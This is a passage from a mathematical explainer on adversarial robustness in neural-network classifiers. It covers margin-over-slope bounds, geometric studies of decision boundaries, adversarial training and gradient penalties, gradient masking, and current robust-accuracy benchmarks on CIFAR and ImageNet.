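
### Margin divided by slope

Let $c$ be the predicted class at $x$, and for each rival class $j$ let $g_j = f_c - f_j$ be the difference between the two scores. The decision can change only where some $g_j$ falls to zero. If $g_j$ has Lipschitz constant $L_j$ within distance $R$ of $x$, then any change $\delta$ of length up to $R$ leaves

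$$g_j(x + \delta) \;\geq\; g_j(x) - L_j \|\delta\|,$$

which is positive while $\|\delta\| < g_j(x)/L_j$. The distance to the nearest changed decision is therefore at least

$$\min\Big\{R,\ \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}\Big\}.$$

The two-input classifier with score $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ has a margin of 0.05 at $(0.5, 0)$ and a slope of 0.906, so the bound is 0.0552. Because the score is linear, a step of exactly that length in the steepest direction reaches the boundary. If the attacker's limit applies to each input separately, the right slope is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. That sum is 1 here, so the bound is 0.05 per input.

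The bound uses score differences because scores can rise and fall together. A network with the two scores $100x + 1$ and $100x$ is very steep, and its Jacobian has a largest singular value of 141. But the difference between the scores is always 1, so no change to the input can alter the decision.

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 makes the network 1,000 times flatter, but the margins shrink by the same factor and every decision stays the same. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) construct an extreme case, a network that classifies all its training and test data correctly and whose score can be as flat as one likes. Nearly half of the data lie on its decision boundary, where even the smallest change can flip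 the class. A robust network with the same architecture also fits the data perfectly, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the fragile one, so neither the training loss nor the size of the weights distinguishes them.

### Why the slope at one point can mislead

The input gradient gives the slope only at $x$ itself, and the slope may change a short distance away. For example, the score $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never drops below 0.99, although extrapolating linearly from $x = 0$, where its slope is 10, gives a score of zero at $x = -0.1$.

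A small step can also change a classifier's decision where the gradient is zero. The steep network $a$ from the credit example is zero up to $x = 0$ and then rises to 1 by $x = 0.001$. If a classifier decides by whether $a(x)$ exceeds 0.5, the gradient of $a$ at $x = -0.001$ is zero, but increasing $x$ by 0.0016 changes the decision.

A lemma by Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, leads to a simple condition for when the gradient can be trusted. Take a classifier that decides by the sign of $f$, and consider all points within a distance of

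$$\frac{2\,|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

from $x$. If the gradient changes by less than half its length anywhere in that ball, a single step of this length along the gradient (or against it, if the score is positive) flips the sign. The slope along the way stays above half its initial value, so the score moves by more than $|f(x)|$.

### Many small changes that add up

A linear score meets this condition everywhere, since its gradient never changes. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving one input across its full range, from 0 to 1, changes the score by 0.01. Even in the steepest direction, the slope is only $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$.

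Now move every input by 8/255, the usual limit per coordinate. If each change has the sign that lowers the score, the effects add up:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.017,$$

which is 55 times less. An attacker can therefore flip a score of 0.9 that random changes of the same size would practically never flip. A score of 0.1 is more fragile still, as changing each input by less than 1/255 is enough to cancel it. But random changes of 8/255 would flip it only about once in 200 million tries.

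The factor of 55 is the square root of the number of inputs. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove that linear classifiers in general are more robust to random noise than to chosen perturbations, by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A smooth function with a gentle slope can therefore be easy to attack, and testing it with random noise won't reveal this.

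### What tests with random noise miss

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, show how quickly such tests become useless as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat and lies at a distance $\varepsilon$. Draw a random point from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the input, with $\delta$ at least $\varepsilon$. The chance that it falls on the other side is at most

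$$\frac12 \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\Big)^{n/2}$$

for $n$ inputs. With 3,072 inputs and a ball five times as large as the smallest successful attack, this is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$.

They then tested real networks. For three smaller datasets, including one of German traffic signs, they trained separate networks to tell pairs of classes apart. For ImageNet they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. They attacked each test image, and if an attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls up to ten times as large as the successful attack. The table gives the median over the two-class problems for the first three datasets:

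| Dataset | Images open to attack | Of those, flipped by noise up to 2× the attack | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 94.2% | not computed | not computed | 2.5% |

An image counts as flipped if any of the 2,000 perturbations changed its class. Testing the CIFAR-10 networks with noise five times as strong as the attacks would have revealed the weakness in only about one in forty of the vulnerable images.

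Real networks' predictions are nevertheless easier to flip than the formula suggests. If the decision boundaries were flat, 2,000 tries at ten times the attack size would succeed on at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but they succeeded on 40.6%. Either the boundaries bend around the images or the attack algorithm missed some closer points on them.

The noise test also detects the weakness when the data are close enough to the boundary. In the linear example, random changes of 8/255 flip the sign of a score of 0.01 more than a quarter of the time. Sutton and colleagues prove something similar for data whose typical distance from the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

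### Pockets, linearity or fragile features

Researchers have long disagreed about whether adversarial examples come from irregular functions. Szegedy and colleagues thought they did, and described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. On MNIST, chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hard to read, still left 51% correctly classified.

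A region can be hard to reach with random noise even if it isn't a small pocket. In the linear example, noise almost never reaches the wrong class, although that class fills half of the input space, on the far side of a plane.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Their evidence, as Bubeck and colleagues describe it, was that a single gradient step is enough to find such examples. The results of Szegedy and colleagues also fit this view. On MNIST, the average distortion at which a linear classifier got every image wrong was 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. If irregularity were the main cause, the linear classifier should have been much harder to fool.

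A third view, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the class but that small changes can erase. An example by Fawzi and colleagues shows such a pattern. Each image contains either one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ if the line is vertical and darker by $a$ if it is horizontal. A person would classify the images by the direction of the line. A linear classifier can't use the direction, because the two kinds of line have the same average image, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up all the pixels.

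With 5-by-5 images and $a = 0.02$, lowering each pixel by 0.02 cancels the difference in brightness. That change has a Euclidean length of 0.1, while turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes about 2.8. No linear classifier that makes no errors can do better, because when the two classes are equally common, its average distance from the data to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means, or 0.1 here.

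The last two views are compatible, since one is about how far a slope extends and the other is about why training produces it. The idea of pockets implies something more specific, that the boundary should be close to an image in a few isolated directions and far away in the directions between them.

### The boundary in fifty directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this shape around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions. They then measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within the space that those 50 span.

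The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly with each added direction, and it usually varied little between directions. Isolated pockets would have left large gaps. Less often, the boundary did lie much farther away between two of the directions.

They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had also trained on adversarial examples, a method called *adversarial training*. The table shows the accuracy that remains after moving each image by a given length in its first or tenth direction:

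| Length of the change | First direction, ordinary / adversarial training | Tenth direction, ordinary / adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% / 90.8% | 95.3% / 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% / 86.3% | 83.8% / 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% / 79.9% | 10.5% / 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% / 65.4% | 0% / 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% / 36.3% | 0% / 73.6% |

With perturbations of length 0.5, the usual Euclidean limit, the ordinary network failed on every image in each of the first ten directions. Adversarial training moved the decision boundary much farther from the images. It also made the boundary flatter, which is evidence against flatness itself causing the vulnerability. A second, larger architecture gave similar results, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture.

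A purely linear network couldn't produce this pattern either. With ten classes, it has nine flat boundaries around each image, one for each rival class. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, then after at most nine perpendicular directions, every remaining one runs parallel to all the boundaries and never meets them. Fifty directions therefore require curved boundaries. At every boundary point that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

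This evidence is limited because fifty directions are a small part of 3,072, and the search gives only upper limits on the distances. The average distance for random directions also leaves out those in which the boundary lies beyond the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the random directions reached the boundary within that range. MNIST was also different, with fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Still, the results rule out the idea that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have only a few isolated holes near each image.

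### Networks with random weights

Networks that have learned nothing at all are also vulnerable, as several theorems show. Bubeck and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\, \rho(w_i \cdot x),$$

where each $a_i$ is randomly 1 or −1 and the entries of $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the whole input has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. With ReLU, the score and the slope both have a typical size of about 0.7. A step of length around 1 should therefore bring the score to zero if the slope lasts that long, and relative to the input this step is short:

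$$\|\delta\| \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The slope changes little as the input moves. For smooth activations, moving the input by one unit changes the gradient by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is about 2% for $d = 3{,}072$ inputs. The kinks in ReLU networks make the proof harder, but the result is the same if the hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input and not exponentially wide. With high probability, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output. For ReLU, a step along the sum of the vectors $a_i w_i$ also works, and that direction doesn't depend on the input.

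In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) had already proved a similar result for deeper networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They argue that a small change to the input can switch off only a few of the neurons that were clearly on. The rest keep the gradient from becoming small, so following it long enough must change the sign of the output. They also trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with every image scaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units.

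*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) proves a matching lower bound. In very wide random networks, the boundary nearest an input $x$ is usually at least about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ away, again apart from logarithmic factors. In any direction chosen without knowledge of the network, the input can typically move a sizable fraction of its own length before the class changes.

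None of this requires exploding gradients. The limit of De Palma and colleagues doesn't depend on the variance of the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number changes the score and the slope equally, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, show how slowly steepness can grow with depth. If the weights have the usual starting variance for ReLU, there are no biases, and the layers are wide enough, the global Lipschitz constant of a network with $L$ hidden layers is proportional to

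$$\sqrt{d\,(1 + \ln L)}.$$

Going from 1 hidden layer to 100 raises the square root by a factor of only 2.4, but the network with one hidden layer is already vulnerable.

The scale $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is the root mean square of the inputs, which is around 0.5 for photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Paiton and colleagues lost nearly half of its accuracy to perturbations of length 0.1 and almost all of it at 0.25, so the perturbations that fooled it were a few times smaller than this scale. De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained networks directly and found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where training cut the adversarial distances by roughly a factor of three. On MNIST, training left them almost unchanged.

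### Training can prefer a fragile solution

Training could in principle remove this weakness, and on some tasks it can be shown that a robust network exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that gradient descent can end up with a fragile one anyway. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the usual classification losses. If training with very small steps reaches zero loss, the direction of the weights approaches a solution of a particular problem, which is to give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side with the smallest possible weights. (Training may stop at a point that only meets the first-order conditions for this, and the theorem covers such points too.)

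Small weights can be a bad choice. Suppose, for example, that there are 3,072 inputs and 1,000 training examples, each of length $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ and all perpendicular to one another. Half the examples have label 1 and half have label −1.

In the robust solution, each example $x_i$ has its own hidden unit, with input weights $2x_i/d$, bias −1 and an output weight equal to the label. The unit outputs 1 for its own example and 0 for all the others. Each example's score therefore equals its label, 1 or −1, and the slope there is only 0.036. Changing the sign of any example's score requires moving the input by more than 13.9.

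The cheap solution has only two hidden units. The input weights of the first are the sum of all positive examples divided by $d$, and those of the second are the same for the negative examples. The score is the first unit's output minus the second's. Again every score is exactly 1 or −1. But now subtract a small multiple of

$$z = \sum_i y_i x_i$$

from a positive example. This turns the first unit down and the second one up, and a step of length

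$$\sqrt{\frac{3072}{1000}} \approx 1.75$$

brings the score to zero. Adding the same vector to a negative example has the same effect.

The margins are equal in both solutions, but the second is about 16 times as steep in the worst direction. It also has a much smaller weight penalty. As in the case with one input, a hidden unit's penalty is its output weight times the length of its input weights and bias together. Each unit of the robust solution has a penalty of about 1, mainly because of the bias, so the total is about 1,000. The two shared units of the second solution have a total penalty of 0.8.

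Vardi and colleagues prove that every network that meets the first-order conditions has a short perturbation of this kind, whatever its width and starting weights. One vector works for all the training examples, which fits the experimental finding that a single perturbation can fool a network on many images. The vector depends only on the training data, so it carries over to other such networks trained on the same data. This at least partly explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but it doesn't explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw some transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

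The theorem's main restriction is the size of the training set. If the examples are perpendicular, there can be at most about a third as many as the network has inputs, and if they are random, far fewer. The theorem extends to larger training sets if few enough examples end up with exactly the smallest margin. In experiments, the same vector also flipped the classification of almost all examples in training sets much larger than the number of inputs.

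The result also limits an explanation by Fawzi and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. They showed that a quadratic classifier could recognize the direction of the lines in small images and was much harder to fool. In the example with 1,000 points, the network is flexible enough, but the preference for small weights leads away from the robust solution.

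### Fitted label noise

If a network fits a wrong label exactly, that training point is an adversarial example for any nearby input that has the same true class and is classified correctly, however smooth the network is. With 10,000 training points scattered over a unit square and 1% of them mislabeled, the nearest mislabeled point is typically about 0.05 from a new input. If the new input meets those two conditions, moving it that far is enough to change the network's answer.

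This argument is much weaker for images, because in high dimensions even the nearest training points are far apart, as on the 500-dimensional spheres. A mislabeled image that far away doesn't explain an attack of length 0.25 unless the network extends the wrong label far beyond that image. Gamba and colleagues found that their large networks did extend wrong labels over wide neighborhoods, but they didn't measure how close those neighborhoods came to correctly classified test images.

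Fitting noise also makes the whole function steeper unless the model has many more parameters than training examples, according to the law of robustness. Dirksen and colleagues point out that the proof requires an exact fit, so a network that doesn't fit all of the noise may avoid this added steepness.

Accurate classifiers were vulnerable on both the two concentric spheres and the images of lines, even though neither dataset had wrong labels. Fitting noisy labels is only one of several causes of adversarial examples.

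### Failures without an attacker

People also use trained networks to predict things that are hard to measure directly. A reward model predicts how a person would rate an answer, a value function predicts the long-run result of an action, and a surrogate model replaces a slow physics simulation. A program then searches for the input with the best predicted result. This search favors inputs for which the network predicts a better result than the true one, even though nobody is trying to fool the network.

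The minimum-norm fit in the four-point example shows how this goes wrong. A program that minimizes the output over the range of the data selects the spike at −9. One that maximizes the output over all $x$ from 0 to 1 selects one of the two ends, where the prediction is 41.

Smaller errors can also mislead a search. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate designs, all with a true value of 0. For 990 of them, the training data are dense and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 10 lie in a sparsely sampled region, where the standard deviation is 1. The highest prediction is typically about 0.3 among the 990 and about 1.5 among the 10. The search picks one of the 10 about 99% of the time, even though they make up only 1% of the candidates and are no better than the rest. Testing the model on random candidates would rarely reveal an error as large as 1.5.

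A gentle slope protects less against a search than against an attacker, because the search isn't limited to small moves. A slope of 0.1 over a distance of 100 still changes the prediction by 10.

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, searched for inputs that maximized the error of learned physics models. They found inputs within normal operating ranges that raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, while random changes of the same size almost never caused large errors. This shows that models with excellent test accuracy can still have large errors within normal operating ranges. It doesn't show how often an ordinary design program would reach such inputs, because the search deliberately looked for them.

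## Training methods that flatten the response

Ordinary training lowers the error at the training inputs but does not penalize steep slopes there. Several methods change the training objective so that steepness near the data also raises the loss. The most successful is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs perturbed to increase its error.

### Adversarial training

For each training example, adversarial training looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the changed input:

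$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Solving the inner maximization exactly is impractical for a large network, so an attack algorithm approximates it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses an attack that starts from a random change and takes ten steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss, then trims any total change above 8/255 back to that limit. A training step with this attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

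For small $\varepsilon$, the inner maximization has a simple solution. The loss changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell$, and if each input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst choice is to move every input by the full amount in the direction of its partial derivative's sign. The objective then becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \varepsilon \sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\Big|\Big].$$

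If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the Euclidean length of the gradient replaces the sum. So to first order, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the input gradient of the loss.

This penalty affects weights even in directions where the data do not vary. In the two-input classifier with score $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, the second input is 0 in all the data, so ordinary training never changes the weight 0.9. An attacker who can move each input by 0.02 can lower the score by $0.02 \times (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.02$, and 0.018 of that comes from the second weight. Adversarial training therefore pushes this weight towards zero. At zero, the attack would lower the score by only 0.002, and the predictions on the data would be the same.

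Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, make the link with gradients precise for networks with one hidden layer. They study a closely related objective with weight decay, and let the attack size shrink as the network and the training set grow. In the limit, training selects from the most accurate functions one that minimizes

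$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, \mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f],$$

where $\mu$ is the density of the data, $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and $[f]$ measures how large the weights have to be to produce $f$. In a two-dimensional example where several boundaries are equally accurate, ordinary training produced a boundary that wiggled to fit individual points. Adversarial training produced a much shorter one, partly parallel to the axes. The sum of absolute values favors such boundaries, because a gradient of length 1 costs 1 if it points along an axis and about 1.41 if it points diagonally.

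Many of the strongest results use a variant called TRADES, which separates accuracy from stability:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to keeping them stable.

### Penalties on the slope

One can also penalize the slope directly, without running an attack. The two usual penalties are

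$$\lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda \sum_{i,j} \Big(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2.$$

The input-gradient penalty flattens the loss, and the Jacobian penalty flattens the scores. Both require differentiating a derivative. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second computes how that gradient changes with the weights. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, but a random combination of the outputs gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty from a single pass.

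Scaling up a network's scores can raise the Jacobian penalty while lowering the input-gradient penalty, because the loss, like the softmax probabilities, is nearly flat wherever the network is confident and correct. For example, multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the Jacobian penalty by 100 without moving the decision boundary. At a correctly classified example whose margin was 1 before the scaling, the input-gradient penalty falls almost to zero.

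Both penalties are averages over training examples, so they do little to constrain the curve between those examples. In the four-point example, the labels 1 and 0 sit at 0.40 and 0.41. A curve that passes through both points and is flat within 0.002 of each has a penalty of zero, but it must drop from 1 to 0 in the remaining 0.006. Its slope there averages about −167, steeper than the −100 of the straight line.

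### Curvature and local linearity

Even a short distance from a training point, a small gradient can be misleading. Suppose the loss at an input is 0.01 and its gradient is zero, but its curvature in one direction is 1,000. A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by

$$\tfrac12 \times 1000 \times 0.1^2 = 5,$$

which takes the probability of the correct class from 99% to below 1%.

A curvature penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a short distance $h$ in a chosen direction $v$, often that of the gradient itself:

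$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x + hv) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2^2.$$

This costs one more gradient computation and controls only the directions it tests. A local-linearity penalty covers the whole ball of allowed changes. Its central quantity is the largest error of the linear approximation,

$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \big|\ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)\big|.$$

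If each input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the loss anywhere in the ball is then at most

$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(x).$$

A small gradient protects the example only if $\gamma$ is small too. Finding $\gamma$ takes another inner search, which underestimates $\gamma$ if it misses the worst point.

The same problem limits the fastest form of adversarial training, which replaces the multi-step attack with a single full-length step. That step finds the worst change only if the loss is nearly linear. But a network can learn a loss that is low at $x$ and at the end of the step but high halfway between them. Training then appears to go well, while a multi-step attack succeeds almost every time. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting*.

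*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong single-step method collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. When a guard monitored training for signs of collapse, none of four runs collapsed. The networks reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% against perturbations of up to 8/255, which is 0.46 percentage points above the best earlier fast method. The only method that did better in the same comparison was a multi-step one that needed several times as much computation.

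### Suppressing Lyapunov exponents

Kuehn and Wöhrer penalize the growth of small changes inside the network. Their continuous networks, called *neural ODEs*, process the signal from time 0 to time $T$. Their objective adds to the ordinary loss the term

$$\frac{\gamma}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big\{\lambda_{\max}([0, T_1],\, x_i),\ \delta\big\}.$$

The exponent $\lambda_{\max}$ is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent over the first part of the computation, up to time $T_1$. The strength of the penalty is $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the threshold below which the exponent has no effect.

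Because the exponent is a logarithm, the steepest points dominate this penalty much less than they dominate a Jacobian penalty, which uses squared slopes. Halving a slope from 100 to 50 lowers its square by 7,500, and halving one from 2 to 1 lowers its square by 3, but both lower the logarithm by the same amount.

The experiments used two networks trained on 4,000 points from the two interlocking crescents, with $T = 10$ and 100 time steps. One network applies the same two-layer transformation throughout, while the other switches between five simpler ones. The final layer had offset the penalty over the whole computation, but a penalty on the early part alone had more effect. With $T_1 = 2$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first network could stretch small changes by a factor of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ in the early phase before the penalty began to rise. The ridge near the center disappeared,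 and the band of inputs with probabilities between 40% and 60% widened. The second network, with $T_1 = 6$ and $\gamma = 20$, behaved similarly. Penalizing only the early part also takes less computation. The computation needed for the penalty's gradient grows with the square of $T_1$, so it is about 25 times lower for $T_1 = 2$ than for $T_1 = 10$.

Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that this improves robustness, but their evidence is maps of the exponents and probabilities, and they don't report accuracy under attack. A wider band of uncertainty makes confident mistakes near the boundary rarer and may make attacks easier to detect. But it doesn't by itself move the boundary away from the data, so the shortest successful attack could be as short as before.

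Two-dimensional data also leave out much of the difficulty, because thousands of points cover the plane well, no directions are unused, and an attacker has only two numbers to change. Kuehn and Wöhrer expect problems with more inputs to require penalizing several exponents, and they leave image classification to future work.

### Gradient masking

Flattening the response at the data can make a network look robust when it isn't, a problem called *gradient masking*. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defense that makes the gradient useless stops them even if the decision boundary is as close to the data as before.

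A classifier with one input $x$ and score $x - 0.52$ gives a score of 0.04 at $x = 0.56$, so an attacker has to lower $x$ by a little over 0.04 to flip the sign. Suppose a defense first rounds the input to one decimal place. The input 0.56 becomes 0.6, and the score doubles to 0.08. Rounding replaces the constant slope with flat steps separated by jumps, so the gradient at 0.56 is now exactly zero. A gradient attack therefore leaves the input unchanged, and the evaluation records the prediction as robust. But at $x = 0.549$ the rounded input is 0.5 and the score is −0.02, so a change of 0.011 is enough to flip the class, about a quarter of the change needed without the defense.

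Other defenses mask the gradient with random noise or with outputs so confident that the computed gradient rounds to zero. Training can also mask the gradient. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, the gradient at the data leads the single-step attack past the region of high loss.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. For steps like rounding, they kept the real operation when computing the output but replaced its derivative with that of a smooth substitute. In the example, treating the derivative of rounding as 1 points the attack downwards. For defenses that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

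Evaluations now usually combine several attacks. AutoAttack, the standard set used by the RobustBench leaderboard, runs four, including a random search that uses no gradients. If the random search succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, gradient masking is a likely reason. On the networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the random search found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed.

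A model that withstands AutoAttack may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that temporarily allows changes to the input to exceed the limit, then shrinks them back within it. Across 105 robust models, it succeeded more often than AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore only an upper bound on the true value.

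### Current robust accuracy

*VanillaBench* lists the most robust networks on RobustBench, whose newest entry dates from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report vision transformers with nearly the same robustness and higher clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. All the robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack:

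| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy of any undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per coordinate | RobustBench leader | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | RobustBench leader | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% | |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per coordinate | RobustBench leader | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
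| | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per coordinate | RobustBench leader | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Adversarial training can exceed the ImageNet figure. A much larger vision transformer, adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of images, beat the ImageNet records of its time by 11.4 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, the RobustBench leader makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images as the best undefended network. Such gaps arise partly because the networks have different designs. *VanillaBench* compares each robust network with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images is lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit and 3.5 at the Euclidean limit, by 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and by 8.5 on ImageNet. In about half of the pairs, the architectures match only approximately.

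### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

On some data, no robust classifier can match the accuracy of a fragile one. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, while $x_2$ is always 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is always right. But if an attacker can change each input by 0.02, $x_2$ becomes useless, and the best possible robust accuracy is 90%, even with more training data.

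Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a case with a different obstacle. A perfect robust classifier exists, but learning it takes an enormous amount of data. Each example has $d - 1$ coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, and a fixed table $\phi$ assigns a label to each of the $2^{d-1}$ combinations. The last coordinate is $\delta\,\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_{d-1})$ for some tiny $\delta$, so its sign gives away the label. An ordinary learner can read off that sign and be right every time. A robust learner can't, because an attacker can set the last coordinate to zero, so it has to learn the table. If the entries of the table are random, the combinations in the training data reveal nothing about the others. For $n$ training examples, the average robust accuracy is therefore at most

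$$\frac12 + \frac{n}{2^d}.$$

With 1,000 examples and $d = 17$, this is 50.8%, barely better than guessing.

Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10, whose images have more structure than a random table. They split the images into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. Removing the first 512 directions leaves only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. An ordinary network given only the first 16 directions, which hold about 72% of the variance, could fit at least 99% of the training images but got only about 43% of the test images right. So a network can fit the training images from the large variations alone, but it generalizes better from the small ones, which an attacker can easily erase. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 directions and the ones after the 512th, ordinary accuracy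 was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%.

They also varied the number of training images while keeping total computation fixed, using networks with a built-in slope limit, for which a large enough margin is a certificate. Each doubling of the data raised the share of test images with a certificate at a Euclidean size of 36/255 by about five percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less. The networks had enough capacity to fit the CIFAR-10 training images with large margins, but they didn't keep those margins on new images.

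### What synthetic images add

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers make more with diffusion models, which learn to generate images like those they were trained on. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real images and 50 million generated ones. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack:

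| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

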